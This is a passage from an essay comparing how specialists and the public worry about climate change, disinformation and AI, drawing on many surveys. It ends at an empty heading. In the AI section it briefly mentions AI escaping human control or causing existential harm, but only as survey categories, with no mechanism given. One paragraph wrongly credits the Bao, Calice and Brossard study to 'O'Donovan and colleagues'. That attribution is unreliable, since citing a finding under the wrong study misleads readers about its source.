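In 2024, the Guardian's Damian Carrington ran a larger survey, asking 843 lead authors and review editors of IPCC reports since 2018 how high they thought temperatures would rise by 2100. Common Dreams reports 383 replies and Table.Media's *Survey* (2024) reports 380. Both figures give a response rate of about 45%, which is good for a survey of busy people. Of those who replied, 77% predicted at least 2.5 °C, nearly half predicted 3 °C or more, and only 6% thought the world would keep to 1.5 °C. Carbon Brief's *World’s top climate scientists expect global heating to blast past 1.5C target* reports that many foresaw a "semi-dystopian" future of famine, conflict and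 mass migration. The true share expecting at least 2.5 °C would be 35% if none of the people who didn't reply expected it and 90% if all of them did, though neither extreme is likely.

The most informative of these surveys is *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* (Wynes, Davis and colleagues, 2024). The researchers emailed 909 IPCC authors from all three working groups in late 2022, and 211 (23%) completed the questionnaire. Respondents gave their best estimates of the maximum warming by 2100, the chance of reaching 3 °C, when the world would reach net zero, and how much carbon dioxide people would remove from the air each year by 2050. Net zero is the point at which people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they emit.

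Respondents' median estimate of warming was 2.7 °C, and 86% expected more than 2 °C. Their median estimate of the chance of reaching 3 °C was 50%. Independent analysts had projected 2.7 °C if governments continued existing policies and 2.1 °C if they kept all their promises. The typical author therefore expected about as much warming as analysts had projected under existing policies, and did not expect governments to keep all their promises.

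The same respondents seemed much more hopeful when asked about net zero. Their median date for reaching it was 2075, which corresponds to about 2 °C of warming in the IPCC's scenarios. Wynes and colleagues suggest that respondents may think the models underestimate warming, may not know the scenarios well, or may answer more optimistically when a question is framed positively. Someone who saw only the net-zero answers could conclude that climate scientists expect the world to come close to its targets.

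Wynes and colleagues predicted that authors who work on solutions would be more optimistic than those who work on impacts. They were right about one question out of four, the chance of reaching 3 °C. The median estimate was 60% among the impacts specialists, 50% among the physical scientists and 40% among the solutions specialists. The groups didn't differ significantly on expected warming, the date of net zero or carbon removal. This is only weak evidence that people who study the damage are more worried than people who study how to prevent it.

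Authors also tended to think that their colleagues agreed with them. Whether they expected 2 °C or 4 °C, they usually believed that their own estimate was close to the average view. One scientist's account of what "most of us" fear is therefore a poor substitute for a survey, even when the scientist is sincere and knows the field well.

New Scientist surveyed IPCC contributors in 2025 about solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. SRM360's *Climate Scientists Expect SRM Deployment Attempt This Century* reports that 120 of nearly 800 replied, about 15%. Two thirds of respondents expected a country or private group to attempt it on a large scale this century. Yet 64% disagreed that anyone should consider it even if the world were certain to pass 2 °C, and 81% wanted a new international treaty to govern it. The low response rate makes the exact percentages unreliable,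 but opposition on this scale suggests that climate scientists are not so frightened of warming that they would accept anything to stop it.

All these forecasts of warming depend on what governments, companies and voters will do, and a physicist who models clouds has no special knowledge of that. The public can be pessimistic about it too. In Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026), about six in ten Americans said that countries would not do enough to avoid the worst effects. Specialists and the public seem to agree more on this than on the cause of warming, although nobody has asked both exactly the same question.

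### Scientists and economists

Experts can disagree widely about how much harm a given amount of warming would do. For *Expert Opinion on Climatic Change* (1994), the economist William Nordhaus asked 19 experts from several disciplines to estimate how much world economic output would fall in three scenarios. For 3 °C of warming by 2090, the average answer was 3.6%, but individual answers ranged from nothing to 21%. The natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times as high as those of mainstream economists.

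The group included only a few natural scientists, so the exact ratio means little. But the disagreement was real, and the respondents' comments help explain it. One thought the difference climate change made to the world would be very hard to see. A career atmospheric scientist was amazed that economists could estimate economic damage from a single number, the average global temperature.

Economists had a decent argument for their low figures. Most output in rich countries comes from offices, factories, shops and hospitals, which can operate in climates as different as Helsinki's and Singapore's. Farming, which suffers most from bad weather, is a few per cent of the total. The best reply is that farming's share is small only because food is cheap, and failed harvests would make it expensive. Estimates of lost output also omit much of what worries natural scientists, such as the extinction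 of species. So economists and natural scientists disagree partly about facts and partly about what to count, much as Slovic's experts and laypeople did about nuclear power.

It isn't clear which profession should count as the experts on the damage from climate change. Estimating that damage requires working out how emissions change temperatures, how temperatures change harvests, storms and coastlines, and how people respond. Natural scientists know the early steps best, and economists know the last one best. Nordhaus's survey shows concern rising with expertise if natural scientists count as the experts, but falling if economists do.

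Economists in later surveys were more worried. For *Gauging Economic Consensus on Climate Change* (2021), Peter Howard and Derek Sylvan wrote to 2,169 economists who had published on climate change in leading economics journals, and 738 (34%) replied. Of those, 74% agreed that "immediate and drastic action is necessary", up from 50% in a similar survey in 2015. Their typical estimate was that warming on its current path would cost about 5% of world output a year by 2075. This is well above what mainstream economists told Nordhaus, but Howard and Sylvan surveyed only economists who had chosen to write about the climate, so the difference may not come entirely from a change of mind. The increase in agreement since 2015 is better evidence that economists' views changed.

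Economists and climate scientists still differ. In *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2019), Robert Pindyck asked both groups about the chance of very large economic losses and the emission cuts needed to prevent them, then used their answers to calculate what each tonne of carbon dioxide costs the world. The climate scientists' answers implied a cost nearly twice as high as the economists' did, which is a large disagreement but far smaller than a factor of 20.

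### Knowledge and concern among the public

If specialists worry more because they know more, one might expect laypeople who know more science to worry more too. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (2012). They asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk climate change poses to human health, safety or prosperity on a scale from 0 to 10. Participants also answered basic science questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and did some math problems.

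People who scored higher on tests of science and numeracy were slightly less worried about climate change. The correlations were tiny, about −0.05 for science and −0.09 for numeracy, so on average knowledge made practically no difference to how worried people were.

The average combined opposite trends in two groups, which Kahan and colleagues distinguished by their cultural values. People who favoured equality and collective responsibility were generally worried about climate change, and slightly more so if they were more scientifically literate. People who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom were much less worried, and their concern fell as literacy rose. The gap in concern between the groups was therefore wider among the most scientifically literate people than among the least. Concern about nuclear power fell as literacy rose in both groups.

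Kahan argues that people use their reasoning skills to defend what their group believes. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but it can greatly affect how friends and colleagues treat that person. People who are good with numbers are better at finding reasons for the views that keep them in good standing with their group.

Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff (2017) found the same kind of split in other American survey data. People with more education or science knowledge were more divided on climate change, human evolution and stem-cell research, but there was little sign of this on genetically modified food or nanotechnology. Knowledge doesn't always polarise people, but it seems to on subjects where politics or religion already divides them.

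The finding has held up better than Kahan's explanation of it. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2021) pointed out that well-informed people on each side may have started with different beliefs because they had absorbed more from the sources they trust. They could then reason honestly from those beliefs and still disagree widely. Kahan's survey can't distinguish this from motivated reasoning because it recorded people's views only once.

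Jing Shi and colleagues (2016) tested people in six countries on their knowledge of climate change instead of science in general. Those who knew more about its causes were more concerned, even after the researchers allowed for their values. Knowing more about the physics of carbon dioxide had no effect on concern or slightly reduced it. This supports the idea that relevant knowledge raises concern. But a question about the causes of climate change partly tests whether someone believes the scientists, just as reassuring questions about radiation partly tested whether people in Colorado and New Mexico liked nuclear power.

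The political divide is now very large. YouGov found in December 2025 that 82% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought climate change was likely to do serious damage to the global economy. The Republican figure had been 48% that May. Republicans' knowledge of climate science can't have changed that much in seven months, so the drop must come mostly from politics or from differences in who answered the poll.

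These findings don't contradict the pattern among scientists, because a person who scores full marks on Kahan's science questions is still much closer to the average citizen than to someone who has published twenty papers on the climate. But they do count against the stronger claim that worry rises with every increase in knowledge. For Americans outside the field, more general science education has mostly meant firmer opinions on both sides. Many of them are also mistaken about what specialists think. According to NCSE's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), only 58% know that most scientists think global warming is happening, and 20% believe that scientists disagree a lot.

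### Whether climate researchers are biased towards alarm

Sceptics can attribute the greater concern among experts in surveys of scientists to self-selection and career incentives. On this view, people who already care about the environment are more likely to study the climate, and they have reason to stay worried because frightening results are more likely to bring grants, press coverage and good jobs.

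Two thirds of the IPCC authors who answered Nature's survey said they engaged in climate advocacy, mostly by giving speeches and publishing. Of these advocates, 40% had contacted lawmakers and a quarter had joined demonstrations. *Advocacy*, an article that draws on interviews with 47 climate scientists, describes the worry that campaigning makes people think political values have influenced the science. Scientists are aware of this problem, and nearly three quarters of Nature's respondents wanted the IPCC itself to stay out of advocacy.

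Scientists can also face pressure towards restraint. Wynes and colleagues cite an argument by Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and others that scientists prefer to err "on the side of least drama", because restraint looks professional and a dramatic forecast that fails is embarrassing. They found weak evidence for this in their own survey, where respondents thought their peers were slightly more optimistic about net zero and carbon removal than those peers were. One in ten of New Scientist's respondents had avoided working on solar geoengineering to protect their reputation, so researchers can be penalised for what they study. Nobody has measured whether the pressure towards alarm is stronger than the pressure towards restraint.

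Climate scientists' claims can be checked against measurements, so judging them doesn't require studying the scientists' motives. Thermometer records show the warming. The lower atmosphere has warmed while the stratosphere has cooled, a pattern expected from greenhouse gases but not from a brighter sun. The IPCC's summary, which the American government's page *Isn't there a lot of disagreement among climate scientists about global warming?* reproduces, describes the scale of recent changes as "unprecedented over many centuries to many thousands of years".

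Past forecasts are an even better test of whether climate scientists exaggerate, because they were made before the outcome was known. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with later observations. Ten were consistent with the observations. Because a projection can also miss by assuming the wrong future emissions, even if it models the climate well, the paper then tested how much warming each one predicted for a given change in greenhouse gases and other influences. On that test, 14 of the 17 were consistent with the observations. Most of the projections did not overestimate warming, which is evidence against systematic exaggeration in the field.

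Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes (2023) assessed the warming projections that scientists at the oil company Exxon, later ExxonMobil, made or reported between 1977 and 2003. They found that between 63% and 83% were accurate, depending on the test. The average projection was about 0.2 °C of warming per decade, much the same as academics and governments were predicting. Exxon had a financial incentive to hire scientists who would find its product harmless. If a tendency towards alarm had produced the other projections, it would be very hard to explain why Exxon's scientists reached much the same result.

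This record is good evidence that climate scientists can predict how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, but weaker evidence for the rest of what they told the Guardian. Researchers have overestimated emissions before. For years, many studies of future impacts used a scenario of very high emissions that the IPCC now considers implausible, often presenting it as business as usual. Few past forecasts of social collapse can be checked against what happened. In 2005 the United Nations University warned that there could be as many as 50 million environmental refugees by 2010, but nobody could say afterwards whether this had come true because there was no agreed definition of an environmental refugee.

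## Disinformation: how specialists and the public differ

The public already worries so much about disinformation that specialists would have to be very alarmed to worry more. In spring 2025, Pew asked adults in 25 countries how serious a threat various problems posed to their country. *False information online as a threat* (Fagan, Smerkovich and Prozorovsky, 2025) reports that a median of 72% called the spread of false information online a major threat, and only 5% saw no threat in it. Majorities held the first view in every country except Israel, where 43% did (Pew Research Center, 2025). Concern had stayed fairly stable over the years and was higher among older people and people on the political left.

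Euronews (2025) reports that the survey sampled more than 31,000 people and that false information ranked as the top threat in five of the ten European countries, including Germany and the United Kingdom. Across all 25 countries, its lead was very small. Mail & Guardian (2025) gives medians of 70% for the global economy and 69% for terrorism.

People often cite the World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual Davos meeting of politicians and executives, as evidence that experts are also worried. Each year the Forum surveys its contacts about 33 global risks. Misinformation and disinformation, which it counts as one risk, came first over a two-year horizon in the 2025 report, according to IISD's *Environmental Risks Dominate Ten-year Horizon*. They came second in the Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), behind "geoeconomic confrontation", which includes sanctions and trade wars. When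 the Forum asked which single risk was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, misinformation and disinformation came fifth, with about 7% of the answers.

In *Truth and democracy in an era of misinformation* (2024), the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky cited an earlier edition of this ranking as the view of "nearly 1500 experts". Most of them are not experts on disinformation. The World Economic Forum describes them as academics, business people, officials, civil society figures and other "decision-makers and thought leaders" from its network. A bank executive, for example, may know a lot about inflation but no more about disinformation than a well-read member of the public.

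A risk may fall in the ranking only because other worries have grown. Biodiversity loss, for example, dropped five places to 26th over the two-year horizon in the World Economic Forum's 2026 edition, though the threat to wildlife had presumably not eased since the year before.

### What misinformation researchers think

*A survey of expert views on misinformation* (Altay, Berriche and colleagues, 2023) covered 150 academics who had worked on the subject. The researchers found them through Google Scholar, two academic conferences, a French network of specialists and recommendations from other respondents. More than a quarter were American. On politics, 126 placed themselves left of centre and seven slightly right of centre. Left-wing people in Pew's survey were more likely to call false information a major threat, so one would expect this group to be worried based on its politics alone.

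The respondents didn't agree on what misinformation is. The most popular definition, chosen by 43%, was "false and misleading information", and another 30% added that people must spread it unintentionally. Large majorities counted pseudoscience and conspiracy theories as misinformation and excluded satire. Psychologists defined misinformation much more broadly than political scientists did, and were also much more likely to believe that it had decided a presidential election.

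| Statement | Psychologists (39) | Political scientists (22) |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda is misinformation | 72% agree | 36% agree |
| Hyperpartisan headlines are misinformation | 64% agree | 23% agree |
| Clickbait headlines are misinformation | 54% agree | 22% agree |
| Misinformation played a decisive role in the 2016 US election | 54% agree, 26% disagree | 14% agree, 73% disagree |

Among all 150 respondents, 40% agreed with the statement about 2016 and 39% disagreed. Altay and colleagues tested whether psychologists blame misinformation for more because they define it more broadly, but the results were inconclusive.

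Another possible explanation is that the two professions study different parts of the process. Psychologists often study how a person comes to believe a false claim, in experiments where every participant sees the claim. Political scientists study elections and know how hard it is for any campaign message to change a vote. If political scientists are the better experts on what decides elections, concern about this particular harm falls as expertise rises. There were only 22 political scientists, so 73% means 16 people, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

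The question is also a strange measure of concern, because the answer depends partly on how close the election was. Fewer than 80,000 votes in three states decided the 2016 election, so a very small effect could have changed the result, while a far larger effect would not have changed a landslide.

The respondents agreed more on some other points. Most (79%) thought social media had made the problem worse, but 65% also thought people meet more opposing views online than offline, which contradicts the popular idea of the online echo chamber. Only 32% said belief in misinformation and conspiracy theories was higher than ten years earlier, while 36% disagreed and the rest took neither side.

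The researchers were much more united about what to do. 89% wanted platforms to change their design, 80% supported content moderation, and 70% wanted stronger regulation to hold platforms accountable. A respondent could doubt that misinformation had decided a presidential election and still want governments to act against it. The support for these measures suggests the researchers were very concerned, but Altay and colleagues did not ask them how large a threat misinformation was overall.

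### A growing pessimism

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organisation based in Switzerland, has surveyed researchers every year since 2023. It asks whether they expect the information environment to get better or worse. The term means the media, platforms and search engines through which people learn about the world.

The share of experts expecting the information environment to worsen rose from 54% in 2023 to 63% in 2024 and 72% in 2025, according to IPIE's *Trust Under Threat* (2025). In the latest survey, of 470 experts in 71 countries, three in four expected it to worsen over the next year, which IPIE (2026) calls the highest level so far.

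Some of this rise could come from changes in who took part. The first survey, described in IPIE's *Trends in the Global Information Environment* (2023), went only to researchers who had written a relevant peer-reviewed article, and 289 replied. By 2025 the panel was also recruiting through professional associations, academic networks and targeted invitations. Only 17% of those invited in 2025 replied, so the share of pessimists among everyone invited could be anywhere from 12% to 95%. Still, the increase has continued for three years in a row, and recruitment is unlikely to have pushed the answers the same way every time.

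A more serious problem is that the question covers only the direction of change, so a researcher who thinks the harm is small but growing counts as a pessimist, while one who thinks it is enormous but stable does not. The respondents were also thinking about much more than false content. In 2025, three quarters called digital platforms' lack of accountability a big or extreme threat.

Researchers' own troubles may have made them more pessimistic. A third of the 2025 respondents censored themselves on social media because they feared for their careers, and nearly a quarter feared losing funding. *Misinformed about misinformation*, a 2024 commentary from within the field, describes American academic institutions closing after lawsuits over their research on misinformation. Researchers who have had these experiences have a personal reason for pessimism, but also first-hand knowledge of one way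 in which things are getting worse.

The pessimism is unlikely to come from the people running the survey. Altay co-edited IPIE's *Trends in the Information Environment* (2025), and his 2023 paper contrasts experts' "sobering views" with alarmist public debate.

### The dispute over the size of the harm

Climate scientists can check their projections against the temperature record. Misinformation researchers have no test as conclusive, and they openly disagree about how much harm misinformation does.

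In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Nature, 2024), Budak, Nyhan and colleagues argue that public debate exaggerates how much false and extreme content people see on social media. They rely heavily on records of what people looked at. Around the 2016 American election, articles from 490 untrustworthy websites made up 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites. In another study, which also counted television, fake news sites made up 0.1% of what Americans watched and read.

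This exposure was also concentrated among very few people. During the same election, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. Less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of vaccine-sceptical content between 2016 and 2019. Budak and colleagues conclude that the typical user sees even less false content than the average, and that the people who see the most usually seek it out.

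A true figure can give a misleading impression of how much disinformation people see. For example, Facebook reported that posts by Russian trolls had reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, and newspapers repeated the figure widely. But those posts made up only 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds, or one post in 25,000. At that rate, a user who scrolled past a hundred posts a day would have seen one about every eight months on average. Later research found no link between exposure to Russian influence accounts and changes in voters' attitudes or behaviour.

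Budak and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in these measurements. Most studies classify whole websites, so they count true articles on unreliable sites as false and miss false articles on reliable ones. They rarely capture what people see inside mobile apps. Most of the data come from the United States and Western Europe, and the harm may be worse elsewhere.

In *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024) reply to researchers who play down the problem. They reject the claims that misinformation is too rare to matter and that it has no causal influence on important political or behavioural outcomes. The team includes John Cook and Naomi Oreskes, who also worked on the comparison of climate consensus surveys.

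Lewandowsky, another member of the team, gives the example of the baseless claims of fraud in the 2020 American election, which led a crowd to storm the Capitol in January 2021. In a poll in July 2023, almost 70% of Republicans still denied that the result was legitimate. Experiments show that people believe a false claim more readily after hearing it repeatedly, and that corrections only partly undo the damage.

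The two sides are partly talking about different things. Budak and colleagues limit their argument to false and inflammatory content on social media, which researchers usually trace to unreliable websites and accounts. Claims of fraud in the 2020 election came mainly from the president and his allies, who repeated them at rallies and on television. A politician can deceive tens of millions of people even if obscure websites have tiny audiences, so the exposure figures are compatible with the Republican poll.

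Jennifer Allen and colleagues studied vaccine stories on Facebook. The Pulitzer Center reports that they found misleading stories had a smaller effect on each reader's intention to get vaccinated than some outright fake news did, but a much larger total effect because far more people saw them. Some of the most-read stories in early 2021 came from reputable outlets and had misleading headlines. These findings support what Budak's team says about the small reach of outright falsehoods. They also support Ecker's team on the harm that misinformation can do, if misleading headlines count as misinformation. More than 80% of Altay's respondents wanted the field to pay more attention to subtler forms of misinformation like these headlines.

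The two sides also interpret averages differently. If 1% of American adults consume most of the worst content, that is more than 2.5 million people, and a few thousand are enough to storm a parliament or frighten election workers. Budak and colleagues accept that the risk of real harm is greatest in this group and want platforms held responsible for it. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether misinformation changes everyone else's opinions.

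Direct evidence on the long-term harm from disinformation is hard to get, because nobody can run an experiment that keeps false claims from half a country for ten years. Budak and colleagues say there is no compelling evidence that exposure to misinformation on social media causes massive social harm. Ecker and colleagues fear that policymakers will take this as proof that misinformation is safe to ignore. Budak's team has the better evidence on how rarely most people see content from unreliable sources, which is what it measured. But low exposure to that kind of content doesn't put a limit on the harm from all kinds of misinformation.

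### Fear of other people's gullibility

It is puzzling that so many people call fake news a major threat if most of them see little outright fake news. In *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible*, Altay and Acerbi (2023) studied the psychological sources of this worry. They ran two surveys in the United Kingdom, with 300 people each, then repeated both in the United States with 302 and 299. They registered their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

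Altay and Acerbi found that believing others are more vulnerable to misinformation than oneself was the strongest and most reliable predictor of how dangerous people thought it was. Psychologists call this the "third-person effect". It predicted worry best when the others were distant strangers rather than friends and family. People who think social problems have clear causes and simple solutions were slightly more worried. A dislike of new technology and a general sensitivity to threats had weak and inconsistent effects. The most worried participants were also the most willing to like and share alarming stories about misinformation, which may help the alarm spread.

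The study has limits, some of which PsyPost's *Misinformation alarmism taps into the tendency to view other people as gullible* (2023) lists. People who say they would share a headline may not do so. Altay and Acerbi didn't measure political affiliation, which matters because Pew found more concern on the left. The cause could also run the other way, since people may read that misinformation is widespread and conclude that others are easy to fool.

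The result doesn't show that the worried people are wrong, either. Most people think they are harder to fool than most others, and they can't all be right, but they may be mistaken about themselves. If they are as gullible as they think strangers are, misinformation is at least as dangerous as they fear. Misinformation researchers are split on how easily people are fooled. In Altay's expert survey, 53% agreed that people can tell truth from falsehood.

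### AI-generated content

Either set of findings could be out of date. Most of Budak's exposure data come from before 2022, when convincing AI-made text and video were still rare, and Altay and colleagues sent out their survey within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

The most useful newer survey is *On the same page?* (Weikmann, Wouters and colleagues, 2026), which in the first half of 2025 polled 92 academics, fact checkers and journalists from a European network that works against disinformation. Of these, 90% agreed that AI-generated disinformation would cause confusion about what is real, and 69% that it would undermine democratic debate. Most also agreed that it was part of the moral panic that tends to accompany new technologies, while a third disagreed. The two views are compatible, since people can panic about a real danger. On the question of whether such disinformation would disrupt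 political decision-making, 32% had no opinion.

Weikmann and colleagues also found that professions differed in how strongly they agreed that people will stop believing anything they see. Journalists averaged 5.8 on a seven-point scale, academics 4.9 and fact checkers 4.6. Fact checkers, who deal with fabricated content daily, felt the most competent to handle it. The study included only 16 journalists, but it suggests that the people with the most practice at spotting fakes worry less about this loss of trust than journalists do.

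Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation*, report much greater alarm. Their 54 respondents rated the threat from political deepfake videos at 6.3 out of 7, and 78% named election interference by such videos as an urgent risk. But only 26% worked in disinformation research, fact-checking, journalism or media research. The largest group, at 39%, was AI researchers and developers, who often name disinformation as a leading harm of their own technology. Respondents had to link to their recent work on AI and disinformation, so the sample was limited to people who already considered the subject worth working on. About 12% of those contacted replied.

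AI seems to have made specialists more worried. Respondents to IPIE's 2026 survey were increasingly concerned about generative AI, especially AI-made video, but their biggest concern was still unaccountable platforms. Many specialists therefore seem to think AI is adding to a problem that it didn't mainly cause.

### Whether specialists worry more than the public

Specialists and the public have mostly answered different questions about disinformation, so any comparison is rough. They differ most clearly on how common false content is, and here the specialists who have measured it are much less alarmed than the public. Budak and colleagues cite a survey in which Americans estimated that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation. Most of the studies in their review found that untrustworthy sources make up a few per cent of what people see. Even if those studies missed most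 of the false content, the public's estimate would still be far too high.

Specialists look more pessimistic about the future. The share of IPIE's respondents who expected things to get worse rose by about 20 percentage points between 2023 and 2026, while public concern in Pew's surveys stayed fairly flat. Part of the contrast comes from the questions. "Major threat" is the highest answer Pew offers, so people who already describe false information that way can't report greater concern.

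The public also seems less sure than specialists that AI will make things worse. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 American adults, 35% expected AI to make false information harder to correct, and 46% expected it to make complicated information easier to understand. A far larger share of the European specialists expected confusion, though their question was narrower and more negative.

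Specialists disagree about how much harm disinformation does, partly along disciplinary lines. One could cite IPIE's respondents to liken disinformation to climate change, where experts are more worried than everyone else, or political scientists on the 2016 election to liken it to nuclear power, where experts are less worried.

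## AI researchers compared with the public

People who work on AI are less worried about it than the public is on most survey questions that both groups have answered. This makes AI look more like nuclear power than climate change, which is the opposite of what Graham's remark suggests. But hardly any of these surveys included a question about the probability of a catastrophe. People who work on AI also expect it to have larger effects in general, which can include more harm.

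### A survey of 4,260 researchers

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London describe what they think is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. They defined an AI researcher as anyone who had posted a paper between January 2020 and February 2024 in one of four AI-related categories on arXiv, a website where scientists share work before journals publish it. This definition includes people who build models, people who apply AI tools in other sciences, and social scientists who study AI. Three quarters of respondents said their job mostly involved AI. About the same share worked at universities or research organisations, 81% were men, and a quarter worked in the United States.

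O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors in June 2024 and closed the survey a month later. Their reported response rate of 7.6% matches the number of people who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 whose answers they analysed make up about 4% of those invited. The team assumes that people who answered differ somewhat from those who didn't, but with so many missing answers, no one can say by how much.

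The researchers were much more positive about AI than the British public. Only 9% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the public in a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics. Less than 1% of the researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, while 36% of the public expected no positive impact. The researchers came from around the world, but those based in the UK gave much the same answers as the rest.

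AI researchers and the public largely agreed about how AI could harm people. From a list of possible harms, both groups put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime in their top three. The public ranked worse customer service fourth, while the researchers ranked reduced social contact fourth.

The researchers were also about as willing as the public to restrict AI companies. Among the researchers, 47% of those at universities and 43% of those in industry thought companies should need explicit permission from creators before training models on their text or images. In a British survey, 37% of the public agreed, but a quarter said they didn't know. Excluding people who didn't know, just under half of both the researchers and the public agreed. Two thirds of the researchers thought people who create AI systems should be responsible for what those systems do in the real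 world.

### The one greatest worry

In the survey's best-known result, only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. The team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories by hand. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Another 5.1% worried most about AI hype.

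Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers "Our survey suggests not", which goes further than the data allow. The survey asked respondents for their greatest worry. Their answers show what they prioritize but not how likely they think extinction is. If all 3,718 respondents had worried most about disinformation and also given extinction a 5% chance, none would have named existential risk.

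A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability of extinction or a similarly permanent outcome, and the typical answer was about 5%. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking such questions treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and divided the researchers are. The objection is reasonable, but O'Donovan and colleagues didn't ask how likely any outcome was, so their own survey question can't provide an alternative estimate.

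The 3% also depends on how the team drew its categories, because it counted "alignment and control", which 4.0% of respondents named, separately. Alignment means getting AI systems to act in accordance with human values, and in most arguments for existential risk, the disaster comes about through a failure of alignment or control. If no answer fell into both categories, together they make 7.4%, the fourth most common worry, just ahead of jobs. The true figure could be lower because the team put some answers into more than one category.

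Karanam, who did most of the sorting, accepts that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" and mentions this larger group. Karanam also notes that few of the people who wrote about misuse described a specific case. Someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to make a pathogen could therefore have been counted under "malicious use", along with someone thinking of email scams.

Existential risk is a minority concern even on a generous count. Adding the answers about superintelligent or sentient AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment brings the total to 12% at most. O'Donovan and colleagues are right that most researchers are mainly concerned about something else.

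Most members of the public also appear to put other AI risks ahead of extinction. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025. The most common fear was that AI would cause job losses (64%), followed by people depending on AI for their thinking (56%). The London survey used a different format, so comparing the two can't establish which group puts extinction first more often.

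### American experts and the American public

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, allows a fairer comparison between specialists and the public because Pew asked both groups the same questions in the same country and year. The experts were 1,013 authors and presenters at recent AI conferences who lived in the United States. The answers date from the summer and autumn of 2024. "Highly worried" in the table means extremely or very concerned.

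| Answer | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| AI is more likely to harm them personally | 15% | 43% |
| AI is more likely to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Highly worried about AI eliminating jobs | 25% | 56% |
| Highly worried about a loss of human connection | 37% | 57% |
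| Highly worried about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Highly worried about bias in AI | 55% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |

The experts were far less worried than the public overall, but they were just as worried about bias and slightly more worried about inaccurate information. The largest gaps were on jobs and on how much respondents expected AI to benefit them personally. Companies are competing to hire AI experts, so some of the experts' optimism may reflect their own prospects.

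The larger share of men among the experts doesn't explain most of the difference between the groups. Among the experts, 24% of women and 11% of men were more concerned than excited about AI. If half the experts had been women, the overall figure would have been about 18%, still only around a third of the public's. The figure for American men in general was 46%, nearly twice that for female experts. Pew's figures can't rule out that the difference comes from income, education or an interest in technology that predated the experts' careers.

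Experts' answers to some questions varied with where they worked. Among experts at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. In the London survey, researchers at firms were also more likely than academics to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But about the same share of each group named existential risk as their greatest worry.

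Experts and the public agreed much more about government regulation of AI. Both groups more often feared that it would not go far enough than that it would go too far. Scientists and the public in Colorado and New Mexico also held similar views on how urgently the government should act on nuclear waste.

Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, discussed the results with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. Their interview attributes the public's apprehension to fears that AI will degrade core human abilities and that nobody can really control it. The second fear is close to what worries AI safety researchers, so people can reach it without technical training.

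### High risks and high benefits

In *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts*, Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) asked about risks and benefits separately. A single question about whether someone is more concerned or more excited can hide a lot of worry, because a person who is very concerned but even more excited counts as excited. They defined AI scientists as people at American institutions who were the contact authors of AI-related articles in Web of Science, a database of academic journals. About 8% of those invited, or 2,352 people, answered in spring 2022.

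O'Donovan and colleagues then sorted people by the pattern of their answers. They found that 40.9% of the scientists but 21.2% of the public were "ambivalent", meaning they saw high risks and high benefits. Another 20.6% of scientists and 4.4% of the public were positive, seeing high benefits and low risks. Sceptics, who saw high risks and low benefits, made up 9.5% of scientists and 25.3% of the public. Nearly everyone else gave middling answers.

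About 50% of scientists and 47% of the public saw high risks, counting both the sceptics and the ambivalent. About 62% of scientists and 26% of the public saw high benefits, counting both the positive and the ambivalent. The two groups were about equally aware of the risks, so the difference in their overall attitude came almost entirely from their views of the benefits.

The ratings of individual outcomes, which did not include extinction, follow the same pattern. On a likelihood scale from 1 to 7, the scientists averaged 5.2 and a 2020 sample of Americans averaged 5.1 for AI giving some people too much power. The averages were 5.0 and 5.1 for AI displacing workers, but 5.2 and 3.7 for AI strengthening the American economy.

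This helps explain why only 9% of the London team's respondents thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Many of the other 91% could have seen serious risks and still judged the benefits to be greater. A public that is less hopeful about the benefits will answer the same question more negatively, even if it sees no more danger.

### Seventy-one scenarios

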